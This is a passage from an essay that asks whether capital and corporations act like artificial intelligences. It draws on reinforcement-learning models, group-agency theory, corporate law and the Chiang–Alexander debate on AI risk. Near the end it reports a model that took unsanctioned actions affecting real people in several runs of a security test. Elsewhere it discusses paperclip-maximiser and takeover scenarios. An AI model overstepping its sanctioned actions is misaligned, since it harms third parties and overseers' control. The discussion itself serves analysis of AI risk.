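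Shalizi still thinks Marx was right about how people experience capitalism. People made it, yet each of them faces it as "an autonomous and deeply alien force", and its goals, to the extent it has any, are inhuman. He adds that a bureaucracy can be just as cold, and so can a democracy to one of its own citizens. He advises finding out where each of these systems hurts people and using the others to check it, which can mean relying on markets more or less.

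## Can capital be modelled as a learning agent?

Even if markets have no preferences, capital might resemble a machine that learns to get more of something. In *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, Carissimo and Korecki try to make this idea exact using mathematics from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it rewards. Their model consists of ten propositions, and anything that satisfies them counts as an instance of "Capital".

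### Units, partitions and agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation, *o*, and takes an action, *a*. Its history, *h*, is the list of its observations and actions so far. The agent, *λ*, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. The environment, *e*, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation after any history and action. A reward, *r*, is a number that measures how well a step went.

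Carissimo and Korecki divide Capital into equal units, like cents, and write *ø* for the smallest. Every reward is a whole number of these units, and the capital accumulated by time *t* is the sum of all the rewards so far:

*G*ₜ = *r*₀ + *r*₁ + … + *r*ₜ

Each unit "affords" observations and actions, which means that it lets its holder see and do certain things. A pound in a baker's till lets her buy flour, and she can turn the flour into bread and the bread into more pounds. A set of units under common control is a partition, *U*. The person, company or nation in control is an "agent of capital", and its goal is to enlarge its own partition. One way to write this goal is as the sum

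*π*(*U*) = Σₜ Σₓ *γ*ᵗ *r*(*x*, *t*)

where *r*(*x*, *t*) is the reward that unit *x* earns at time *t*. The agent adds up the rewards of all the units in its partition, from now on. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a forest would bring in 60 units if its owner felled it today, or 10 units a year forever if she harvested it slowly. With a discount factor of *γ* = 0.9, the slow harvest is worth 100, so she keeps the forest. With *γ* = 0.5, it is worth only 20, so she fells it. Two owners with different discount factors can therefore both maximise capital and do opposite things. The model has no discount factor for Capital as a whole, so it can't settle which owner is right.

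The model also leaves out losses. If every reward is a whole number of units, no reward is negative, so accumulated capital can never fall. Allowing negative rewards would be an easy fix, and anyone modelling an economic crisis would need it.

Carissimo and Korecki themselves warn that maximising capital is "ill-defined for an open system", because new actions become possible and old ones disappear for good. An investor in 1850 couldn't have considered airlines, and no company can fish for cod once cod are extinct. There may be no maximum to reach, though an agent can still try to get more. This caveat barely weakens the theory, because people also pursue goals in a changing world.

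### Whose goal is it?

A more serious problem is that the model assumes capital's agency as its first proposition instead of deriving it. The mathematics doesn't supply an argument for it either, because its definition of an agent is about as loose as the one in Russell and Norvig's textbook. Carissimo and Korecki then define the agency of a partition as the number of units in it. By that definition, £1 million in a forgotten bank account has a thousand times as much agency as £1,000 held by a busy trader.

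The goal belongs to the holders of partitions. Suppose two firms have 10 units each. An advertising campaign costs 3 units and wins 5 from the other firm, but if both advertise, the campaigns cancel out.

| | Firm B doesn't advertise | Firm B advertises |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A doesn't advertise | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 12 |
| Firm A advertises | A 12, B 5 | A 7, B 7 |

Each firm does better by advertising, whatever the other does, so both advertise and their total falls from 20 to 14. Both have behaved as perfect agents of capital, yet a single agent that held all 20 units would have spent nothing on advertising. The poster printers receive the 6 units, but they use up paper, ink and labour to earn them.

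Competition can also make the total grow, as when rival firms invest in better machines. In either case, the total changes as a side effect of each firm acting for itself. The firms could escape the trap by merging, which in the model joins two partitions into one. Capital as a whole would have the goal of increasing itself only if one holder owned everything, and then no competition would be left to drive it.

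Carissimo and Korecki acknowledge that their definition is self-referential, since units of capital give agents their powers and the agents are whatever pursues units of capital. They think this suits a study of the whole system. Circular definitions can be harmless, as when money is defined roughly as whatever people accept because they expect others to accept it, but this one can't show whether capital is an agent because it assumes that it is. The model also hasn't been tested. Carissimo and Korecki leave the task of checking it against economic crises, large transfers of wealth and the distribution of capital to future work. That will be difficult, because the propositions don't specify how agents make decisions, so almost any economic record would fit.

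### Intelligent in proportion to what?

Carissimo and Korecki distinguish between qualitative and quantitative processes for deciding what to do with capital. A qualitative process might be an investor's moral refusal to fund weapons. Quantitative processes work on numbers, and Carissimo and Korecki treat them all as optimisation. They conclude that Capital can be artificially intelligent to the extent that quantitative processes make its decisions. One of their examples is a recommendation algorithm, which uses data about users to select whatever will keep them on a platform, so that the platform can sell their attention to advertisers.

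Not every calculation is an optimisation, however. A shopkeeper who adds 20% to the cost of everything uses numbers but doesn't look for the best price. If a thousand funds each run a trading program, there are a thousand optimisers, and many of the funds are trying to profit at one another's expense. Even if programs made every trade, that wouldn't give them a common goal.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, separates the capabilities that may emerge in a group from the goals that may emerge. Carissimo and Korecki don't make this distinction when they say that Capital handles more value than any of its members could and also pursues accumulation. The economy as a whole does handle more value than any member could, but they have shown only that its parts pursue accumulation. They even deny that there is any intent behind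 Capital's products, such as prices, in so far as optimisation drives them. They compare prices to the text of a language model, in which readers find meaning that nobody intended. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier suggestion that capital has something like a will.

The paper does offer one measure that applies to the whole, which is entropy. Here it means uncertainty about what will happen next. For a single unit of capital it is

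*H* = −Σ *q*(*o*) log *q*(*o*)

where *q*(*o*) is the probability that the unit's next observation will be *o*. Suppose each of two units is equally likely to see prices rise or fall. If they are independent, their joint entropy is 2 bits, the same as for two coin tosses. If they always see the same thing, it is 1 bit. An agent that coordinates its units therefore lowers the entropy of Capital. Living things also keep their entropy low, and Carissimo and Korecki hope the measure will allow a more formal comparison between capital and life.

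Low entropy doesn't show a shared goal, though. In the advertising example, both firms are sure to advertise and end up with 7, so the entropy is zero while they are damaging each other.

### Agent or device?

Other researchers have tried to detect agents instead of assuming them. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea of useful description into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device reacts to its inputs by a rule, while an agent chooses whatever serves a goal. If the two start out equally likely, then

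P(agent) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d)

where *M*ₐ is the probability of the observed behaviour according to the agent explanations, averaged together, and *M*_d is its probability according to the device explanations.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It was still classed as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it followed the walls, its path could be explained by a goal of avoiding them, but a simple rule about turning at walls predicted the path much better.

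To apply this to capital, one could record where investment goes each year. The device explanation might be that money flows to whichever industries earned most last year, and the agent explanation that it flows to wherever it will add most to total capital. The two usually predict much the same thing, but they differ when an industry is becoming overcrowded. An agent would stop building before the new factories ruined the old ones, so repeated overbuilding would count against agency. But the method assumes that the behaviour comes from one agent or one device. An economy of many competing agents is neither, so a result of "device" could just mean that the agents are smaller than the economy as a whole.

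In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replaced the choice between two labels with a score. A mouse that goes towards some cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does so scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. They also found that the score for an optimal program fell as they made its goal easier to reach, since success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal. This matters for capital because its long history of growth is often the main evidence that growth is its goal. If most of what people and firms do in an inventive, peaceful economy makes capital grow, its growth is weak evidence of a goal. Growth would be better evidence in conditions where most courses of action would shrink capital.

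The score can't be calculated from historical records alone, because the researcher has to try out different ways of behaving in the same environment, and nobody can rerun the world economy. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such measures are objective. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and point out that the calculations become intractable once several agents influence one another. A firm's behaviour may likewise fit the goals of profit, market share and survival equally well. Researchers can still compare two specific explanations without knowing a system's one true goal.

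### Would it change course?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price would set a different price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe would do nothing if the pipe were wider. The paper uses the rock to criticise the method of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does and so might mistake the rock for an agent because it blocks the pipe perfectly.

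Capital seems to adapt as an agent would, because investment shifts when taxes or technologies change. Finding out what it is adapting to is harder, and requires a change that affects total capital but not the profits of whoever makes the decision. Suppose waste from a dye works costs a fishery downstream £200,000 a year, and a filter would cost the dye works £500,000 a year. If the fishery then grows until the waste costs it £2 million a year, an agent that wanted the most capital overall would now install the filter. If the dye works did so without a law, a payment or a common owner, that would be evidence of a goal above the level of the firm, while continued pollution would be evidence against one.

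The fishery could pay for the filter, or an investor could buy both businesses. Deals like these would make capital behave more like a single agent, and economists can study how often they happen. They are much harder to arrange when the waste harms thousands of small businesses.

Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the old thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Likewise, they count the training of an AI program as an agent, but usually not the finished program, which no longer learns. A defender of capital's agency could say that firms are like finished programs and that competition is like training, because it replaces firms that no longer suit their circumstances. But a program's designers normally choose one reward for the whole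 program, whereas competition selects firms by their individual profits. Even when competition replaces the dye works, nothing in that process makes the successor more likely to spare the fishery.

### When several agents make one

Groups can have goals that none of their members has. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic tries to predict rewards accurately and the actor does whatever the critic rates most highly. Neither seeks the reward, but together they do. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves this for a simple case. In its account, a group is a collective agent if a model that treats the group as one agent makes the same predictions as a detailed model of its many agents, including predictions about what happens when someone intervenes.

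They also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in all, that each vote on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether treating each country as one agent predicted the new pollution levels. Compared with a forecast that nothing would change, the single-agent model cut the error by 95% when each country chose the level that maximised its citizens' total benefit, and by 88.6% when the median voter decided. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the model did 9.3% worse than that forecast, partly because nobody could predict who would be chosen. Whether the same citizens looked like one agent therefore depended on how their country combined their preferences.

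Someone could test capital the same way by imagining one owner of everything and checking whether that owner's best choices match what investors do after a new tax or invention. The advertising firms fail this test because one owner would keep 20 units, while the firms end up with 14.

Even a common goal may not be enough to make two agents act as one. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who want exactly the same thing. In economic terms, they might be two firms choosing a technical standard, both of which want the largest joint profit. That profit is 1 if both use the old standard, 2 if both use the new one and 0 if they differ. If both start with the old standard, neither can raise the profit by switching alone, so they may never switch. A single agent in control of both firms would switch both. The firms would also act as one if each assumed, when choosing, that the other would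 adjust to its choice.

All these tests rely on behaviour, and *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that behaviour can mislead observers about what is happening inside a system. Looking inside an AI system is difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier that examined their internal settings did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. An economy is easier to inspect, because people write down much of how it works in accounts, contracts and meeting minutes. An investigator looking there for capital's own goal would have to find something that tracks total capital and redirects investment to increase it. Finance ministries probably come closest, but each works for one country, and they are part of the governments that Land regards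 as brakes on the process.

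## Are corporations better candidates than capitalism as a whole?

People can learn what a company is trying to do by reading its charter, budgets and board minutes. Capitalism as a whole has no such records, so several writers who see artificial agents in the economy look for them in corporations.

Kuipers regards large corporations as literally intelligent agents and describes how one of them thinks. Some of its knowledge is in databases and reports, but most is in the minds and skills of its staff. Some of its reasoning follows fixed procedures. The rest starts with one person's proposal, which colleagues check against the company's goals before anyone acts on it. His main evidence that a company is distinct from its leaders is that Apple got rid of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers argues that the office politics behind Jobs's removal was also how the company made its decision,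 much as competing signals between neurons are how a person makes one.

The example shows that Apple was not the same thing as Jobs, but not that it was anything more than the managers and directors who defeated him. Kuipers himself thinks that a tiny corporation can't be told apart from the people who created it, and that no corporation is likely to be conscious or able to feel guilt. He also puts governments, unions and churches in the same category as companies, which would mean that people were living with artificial agents long before capitalism.

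### Very old, very slow AIs

Tim Maly's 2013 Quiet Babylon blog post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* starts with an imaginary AI that wants people to press a button, as they do whenever it answers correctly. It behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and have the button pressed continuously. Maly wonders whether profit-seeking firms have a similar history. For a long time they made money mostly by selling people things that improved their lives, so pursuing profit was close to pursuing human good. Then they became able to reshape the world to suit themselves. Maly admits that he put these thoughts together hastily, and that the history of racism and colonialism makes the good early period hard to defend. The East India Company was conquering parts of India in the eighteenth century.

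The science-fiction writer Charles Stross developed the comparison in a talk in December 2017, calling corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year a British law let people create a company by registering it instead of obtaining a royal charter or an act of Parliament. In his account, every company has an overt goal, such as making cars, and an implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because otherwise it goes bankrupt or a rival takes it over. It usually earns revenue by pursuing the overt goal, but it may also change its surroundings to bring in money, as when car makers lobby for laws that favour cars over trams. Such lobbying is good evidence of agency, because the company has found a new way to reach its goal.

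The economist Brad DeLong (2018), in *Must-Read*, reads Stross as using the history of corporations as a template for thinking about AI. Stross drew two warnings from that history. Regulators often come from the industries they regulate, because few other people understand those industries, and then go easy on their former colleagues. Rules also arrive late. Stross said the European rule on cookie notices would have been useful in the mid-1990s, but it appeared in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track people. He expected both problems to get worse with software. He also blamed advertising, which has paid for most of the web since about 1995, for programs that hold people's attention by showing them whatever alarms them.

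These warnings have held up fairly well, but they don't depend on corporations being AIs. Social media companies use software to capture attention because they sell it. Cory Doctorow, who otherwise admired the talk, argued on Boing Boing that if readers had paid a tiny sum for each page, the same companies would have found ways to extract as many of those payments as possible. So we can predict what the software does from its owners' goal, without assuming that the two are alike. Corporate history did not help Stross when he needed to know about AI itself. He saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming "any time soon", but companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

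Kuipers and Stross also disagree about how long corporations last. Kuipers calls them potentially immortal and thinks compound interest gives them a huge advantage over people after several decades. Stross says that a typical company in the S&P 500 share index had a lifespan of 60 years in the 1950s but less than 20 now, largely because companies take one another over. A company can leave the index and still exist, but a takeover often ends it while its factories and patents go on earning money for the buyer. The capital may therefore last for centuries even though the agent that planned its use is gone.

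### Three directors and one product

Showing that a company is more than its managers and directors requires a case in which its judgement differs from theirs. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give one in their theory of group agents, organisations that form and act on their own judgements.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List says an agent must represent how the world is and how it would like the world to be, and be able to act on both representations. He thinks some organisations qualify, because economists and political scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as pursuing goals. Unlike Dennett, he takes success in predicting something's behaviour this way as evidence that it is an agent, not as what makes it one.

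Suppose three directors must decide whether their company should launch a product. They agree that it should if the product is both profitable and safe, and otherwise should not.

| | Profitable? | Safe? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority's views contradict each other. The majority holds that the product is profitable and safe, that the company should launch any product that is both, and that it shouldn't launch this one. Lawyers first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and List credits Pettit with the argument that any group may face it when forming joint judgements.

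If the board voted only on the launch, it would reject the product by two votes to one. But it couldn't tell the engineers what to fix, because most directors think the product would be profitable and most think it is safe. If the board instead voted on profit and safety and let those results decide, the company would launch the product even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

With a third condition, the company can launch a product that all its directors oppose. Suppose the product also has to be legal, and each director doubts a different one of the three conditions. Every condition still gets two votes out of three, so the launch goes ahead. List and Pettit conclude that a company's judgement on a question need not match its members' judgements on that question, since it also depends on how the company combines their views.

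This gives the company its own judgement about the launch, but not its own goal, since all three directors want the same kind of product. The result also depends on honest voting. If B says that the product is unprofitable as well as unsafe, the majority for profitability disappears and B gets the outcome he wants. Anyone who knows the votes and the rule can work out what the company will do, but someone who knew only what each director thought of the launch would predict the wrong decision.

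*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the theory on 14 decisions of the US Supreme Court. In each, a majority of the justices agreed on the ruling and on a reason for it, but they split over the grounds for that reason, so no ground had a majority. If later judges saw the Court as one rational mind, they should have given the reason and its official grounds equal authority. But they treated the reason more favourably than the grounds in nine cases, less favourably in three and equally in two. The paper concludes that judges see the Court as the sum of its members. The difference was small, though, and the Court is a poor stand-in for a board that votes on the premises, because the Court's ruling always goes to the side that most justices favour.

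List and Pettit may be right about companies, but they don't extend their theory to markets. They write that there is "no market or electorate that holds attitudes as an individual does", because the behaviour of individual investors and voters already explains everything. *Collective Wisdom*, a paper on how groups combine judgements, says that a group needs an organisational structure to form them. A central bank's interest-rate committee has such a structure, but a crowd of pedestrians doesn't. A betting market combines its traders' estimates into a single price, but the traders don't adopt that price as their joint view and act on it together, as a company does when its board approves a launch.

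List describes group agents as a special case of AI, with people and procedures as the hardware. One large difference, he notes, is that a group can act only if some of its members do, while an AI system may run with little or no human input once someone has switched it on.

### Do firms maximise profit?

A company could be an agent without being anything like a paperclip maximiser. If firms pursued profit as single-mindedly as a paperclip maximiser pursues paperclips, they would at least set their prices to earn as much profit as possible.

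DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, tested this with checkout records from American food, drugstore and general merchandise chains. They estimated how sharply each store's customers cut their purchases when prices rose, worked out the most profitable prices for each store, and compared those prices with what the stores actually charged.

Suppose a tin of soup costs a chain $1. Its store in a rich town earns the most by charging $3, which sells 200 tins for a profit of $400. Its store in a poor town earns the most by charging $2, which sells 100 tins for a profit of $100. If the chain charges $2.50 everywhere, it might sell 250 tins in the rich town and 50 in the poor one, for a total profit of $450 instead of $500.

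Most of the chains did something like this, charging nearly the same prices in all their stores although customers and competition varied widely. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain gave up $16 million of profit a year. NBER's *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains* (2018), a summary of an earlier version, put the loss at 7 to 9 percent of profits.

One likely explanation is inertia, since setting thousands of local prices is a lot of work for managers. Another is that customers may resent paying more than people in the next town, in which case a single price could be the most profitable policy in the long run and the estimate of lost profit would be too high. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also found that average prices differed between chains roughly as profit-maximisation would predict. So the chains seem to get their overall price level about right but neglect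 local differences. That fits Alchian's point that firms can survive without maximising profit.

Uniform pricing does show a chain acting as a unit. The store in the poor town would earn more at $2, but it charges the price head office sets. If each store set its own prices to suit its customers, the chain would earn more and look less like a single agent.

Stross himself says that real companies have several aims, including growth into new markets and whatever the person currently in charge wants. That makes them less like the paperclip maximiser and more like people, who are agents even though they don't consistently maximise anything.

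### What the law asks of directors

Many people believe that the law forces companies to put profit above everything else, and they often cite *Dodge v. Ford* (1919). Shareholders sued after Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends so that he could expand production and cut the price of his cars. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and made the company pay a large dividend, but it let the expansion go ahead because judges are not business experts.

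American courts still hold directors to a demanding principle but give them a lot of deference. *From Dodge to eBay* (2019) describes a dispute over Craigslist, a classified advertising site whose controlling shareholders ran it largely as a community service. When they made it harder for eBay, a minority shareholder, to sell its shares, eBay sued. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down some of their measures, holding that directors of a for-profit company must promote its value for the benefit of its stockholders.

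Directors who don't announce that they are ignoring profit have much more freedom. Under the business judgement rule, courts presume that a board acted in the company's interests unless someone proves otherwise. If a company gives money to a local school, its directors can say that goodwill is good for sales, and a judge will rarely disagree. The law professor Einer Elhauge argues that managers therefore have considerable discretion to sacrifice profits in the public interest. He adds that they would have this discretion even if the law aimed only at profit, because courts that second-guessed every business decision would do shareholders more harm than good. Directors have less freedom when a sale of the company becomes inevitable. Kuipers cites the 1986 *Revlon* case, in which the court held that the board must then get the highest price for shareholders.

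A more recent case bears on whether capital as a whole has a goal. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder in Meta, the owner of Facebook, argued that the company's directors should consider how their decisions affect the whole economy. Investors usually own shares in many companies, so if Meta makes money by harming other businesses, its shareholders may lose more elsewhere than they gain. The court rejected the argument. Directors in Delaware owe their duties to shareholders as investors in the one company they direct, as the law firm Morris James (2024) explains.

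The rule that the court rejected would have given every company a duty to something close to total capital. In the earlier example, the directors of the dye works would have had to take the fishery's losses into account. Under the rule the court upheld, they have no such duty, even if the same people own both businesses.

The law also lets people change a particular company's purpose. Its founders can write a narrower purpose into its charter or set it up as a benefit corporation. According to *Changing Corporate Purpose* (2026), a benefit corporation's managers are supposed to pursue some benefit besides shareholders' narrow economic interests. Kuipers accepts that many companies pursue profit alone, and that some critics call them psychopaths for it, but he stresses that companies don't have to do so. Directors may resist a change of purpose, but shareholders can replace them and legislators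 can rewrite the law.

### Speed, copies, staff and prison

Bostrom distinguishes three ways to be superintelligent: thinking faster, combining many minds, and thinking better. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* says that corporations come closest to the second, although Bostrom reserves the term "superintelligence" for groups far more powerful than any that exist. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more detailed case against comparing corporations to superintelligences in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*.

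Yudkowsky argues that a corporation's advantage over an individual depends on whether people can divide up the task. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts at once. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than hire the strongest player it could find. Many people working together don't amount to one much smarter person, and they don't think any faster. They also have to communicate, and *The UFAI among us*, a forum post that likewise treats corporations as AI made of people, says corporations are good at passing information down a hierarchy and poor at passing it up. Yudkowsky thinks companies are often worse at strategy than their cleverest employee.

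AI can make a company superhuman at tasks where hiring more people could not. In 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player. As firms hand more decisions to software, they can gain the same advantage in other work and make those decisions faster than any committee. The parts of a business that depend on building factories or waiting for permits will speed up less.

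Another difference that AI reduces is the ability to copy workers. A company can't duplicate its best engineer, so it has to recruit and train other people, who may leave or quarrel, but it can run a thousand copies of a program as soon as it has the computers. Yudkowsky also points out that companies do little to improve the way they think. Few have even tried internal prediction markets, perhaps because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers, and no company can redesign its employees' brains. A company with AI staff can replace every copy at once with a better version, and one that develops AI can use its models to help build their successors.

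Human employees also limit what a company will do. Yudkowsky accepts that tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths towards outsiders, but they consist entirely of people, who might balk at being turned into paperclips. Stross observes that companies keep each worker only as long as software can't do the job more efficiently. This protection weakens as companies replace people who might refuse an order or call a journalist, unless developers build AI systems that refuse such orders too. But replacing employees with AI won't necessarily make a company pursue its goals more single-mindedly. If the AI has goals of its own, it will be unreliable in a new way, and a thousand copies may share the same fault.

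The law restrains companies partly by threatening individuals with punishment. Yudkowsky imagines a company that would profit from assassinating a rival's chief executive. The managers who arranged the murder would risk prison, while most of the gains would go to shareholders. Even with human staff, this restraint sometimes fails. List discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987 and killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts never held anyone responsible in a way that seemed proportionate to the harm. List would hold the company itself responsible in such cases, for instance by seizing its assets or withdrawing its permission to operate.

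Courts could punish a company with AI staff in the same way, but the threat of prison would not deter its software. List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have designed it to act morally or someone has agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI's quality.

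Companies also have to deal with rivals, customers and governments that are roughly as capable as they are. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an AI that improves itself so quickly that a two-month lead over its nearest competitor becomes overwhelming. If all large companies adopt similar AI at about the same time, they become more capable but still restrain one another, whereas competition may stop restraining a company that gets far ahead of the rest.

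Kuipers takes the trend to its limit and imagines a company with no human workers or even shareholders. Current Delaware law rules out a corporation with no humans at all, since every director must be a human being. But the directors could still approve whatever the software recommended, and it would then be hard to tell whether they were actually running the company.

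## Does the comparison with capitalism make AI risk more or less credible?

People who compare corporations to dangerous AI disagree about what the comparison implies. Some conclude that fear of AI is really fear of capitalism. Others think markets and AI models are both impersonal systems for handling information, and that neither wants anything. Still others accept that AI is dangerous and blame capitalism for making it more dangerous. Their remedies range from a stronger welfare state to public ownership of AI laboratories.

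### Strawberry fields

In 2017 Elon Musk told a journalist that an AI given the task of picking strawberries might redesign itself to pick more and more, until it covered the whole earth in strawberry fields and destroyed civilisation as a side effect. His example is a version of Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Chiang (2017), a science-fiction writer, compared this AI to technology companies in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, observing that they pursue growth single-mindedly, ignore the damage and try to destroy their competitors. He argued that Silicon Valley had imagined superintelligence as "no-holds-barred capitalism", though the idea was so vague that people could as easily imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems nobody can understand.

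Chiang thought Musk's AI lacked insight, meaning the ability to step back and ask whether a course of action is a good idea. Most adults have this ability, but he thought corporations showed none of it, because capitalism doesn't reward managers for using it. For example, when Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang found it ironic that people hoped to make future AI "friendly" when nobody had made sure that the goals of Facebook and Amazon matched the public good.

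He accepted that people who feared superintelligence were sincere, but denied that their fears had to reflect a real threat. In his view, billionaires expected an AI to stop at nothing because they had stopped at nothing themselves. He was far more worried about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He wanted companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, without giving it up.

### Stars and fusion power

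The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in a 2018 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that corporations and future AI systems may have something in common. Facebook "knows" that people enjoy friendships away from the screen, because its people know it, but it has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence might likewise understand human values and ignore them.

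Alexander objected to using the likeness between capitalism and AI to dismiss AI risk. A fusion power plant would likewise resemble a star, because both release energy by the same process. Stars are, if anything, evidence that fusion works, and nobody would conclude that they are the real fusion plants and that engineers will therefore never build one.

By the same reasoning, Chiang's point about insight counts against his own view. If a company full of insightful people can behave as though it had no insight, then an AI could understand that nobody wants a planet of strawberries and still plant them. The comparison therefore makes one part of the case for AI risk more credible, that a system can have the knowledge it needs to behave well and not use it. It adds little support to the claim that an AI could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, because rivals and governments limit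 what companies can do.

Chiang was accusing Silicon Valley of projection, or unconsciously attributing one's own faults to others. Alexander is wary of this diagnosis in his own practice. He describes amateur therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she secretly hates them herself, and are then shocked to learn that the husband has been abusing them. A fear can fit someone's psychology and still be justified. Besides, the theory of AI risk came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, not from Silicon Valley billionaires. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the billionaires did. Alexander compares Chiang's argument to doubting global warming because Hollywood celebrities campaign against it and Hollywood has a problem with sexual harassment.

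One of Alexander's readers, who signs as komponisto, defended Chiang by reading the essay as a claim that capitalism is dangerous in the ways billionaires think AI is. That claim would count against the danger from AI only if capitalism were harmless, and Chiang believes the opposite. The defence fits most of the essay, but not the passage in which Chiang doubts that the threat from AI is real.

Chiang also argued that a superintelligence could take almost any form, an argument that didn't depend on anybody's motives. Another reader answered that if a billion forms are equally likely, we still have no reason to think most of them are safe. Even a superintelligent mathematician might want more computers and take whatever it needed to build them. And if one laboratory built a harmless mathematician, another could still build something worse.

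In 2021 Chiang challenged the idea of an intelligence explosion more directly. University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes him as finding it "less plausible" the more one examines its assumptions. Later evidence counts against him. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from the independent evaluation group METR, judges it plausible that the models the AI company Anthropic had in July 2026 had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. In a companion assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. An explosion would require each round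 of improvement to speed up the next, and one doubling of the pace doesn't establish that.

### Would Danes have less to fear?

The best-known version of Chiang's idea comes from a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, which Kottke's *Ted Chiang* quotes at length. Chiang said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He thought people would fear a new technology much less if the whole world were run like Denmark, with health care and child care for everyone and perhaps a basic income. Companies could no longer ruin people's lives by replacing them with machines, and people could judge the technology on its merits.

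Chiang's question is a good way to sort fears about AI. A translator who loses her job to software would be much better off in his imagined Denmark than in a country where she loses her health insurance too. But some other fears would hardly change there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a security test, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The British government's AI Security Institute, which had nothing to sell, ran the test. Commercial pressure may still have contributed to the model's behaviour, since a company built it, but more generous unemployment benefits would not have improved that behaviour.

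Denmark's welfare state wouldn't remove the fear of surveillance either, because even a state without capitalists could use AI to watch its citizens. Klein (2023), in *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*, agreed with Chiang that people should ask who will decide how to use AI. He added that the uses governments could make of it, and in many cases already have, "make the blood run cold".

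Where Chiang is right, the remedies are safety nets, regulation and antitrust enforcement, which may be worth having even if AI never becomes dangerous in any other way. But they are not a substitute for checking what AI systems do. Critics of capitalism have their own reason not to rely on these remedies alone. A cover story in the socialist magazine Jacobin, presented in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, warns that most of the left isn't seriously engaging with AI and so is giving up a chance to shape it.

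### Monsters that already exist

Shalizi, who wrote about the difficulty of Soviet planning, argues in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity has already happened and that we call it the industrial revolution. It transformed human life unpredictably and was over by the end of 1918. It also created markets and modern bureaucracies, vast systems that process information and control people. Shalizi says these systems have an "implacable drive" to expand. He avoids the words "agenda" and "purpose" because he finds them too human for systems that never stop calculating but aren't intelligent in the way people are.

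In 2023 Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell extended the idea to AI in an essay for The Economist. They started from a joke drawing, popular among AI researchers, of a shoggoth wearing a human mask. In H. P. Lovecraft's novel *At the Mountains of Madness*, shoggoths are shapeless slaves who rebel against the aliens that made them. The monster in the drawing is a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text, and the mask is the training that makes it sound friendly. The joke implies that the model may one day turn on us.

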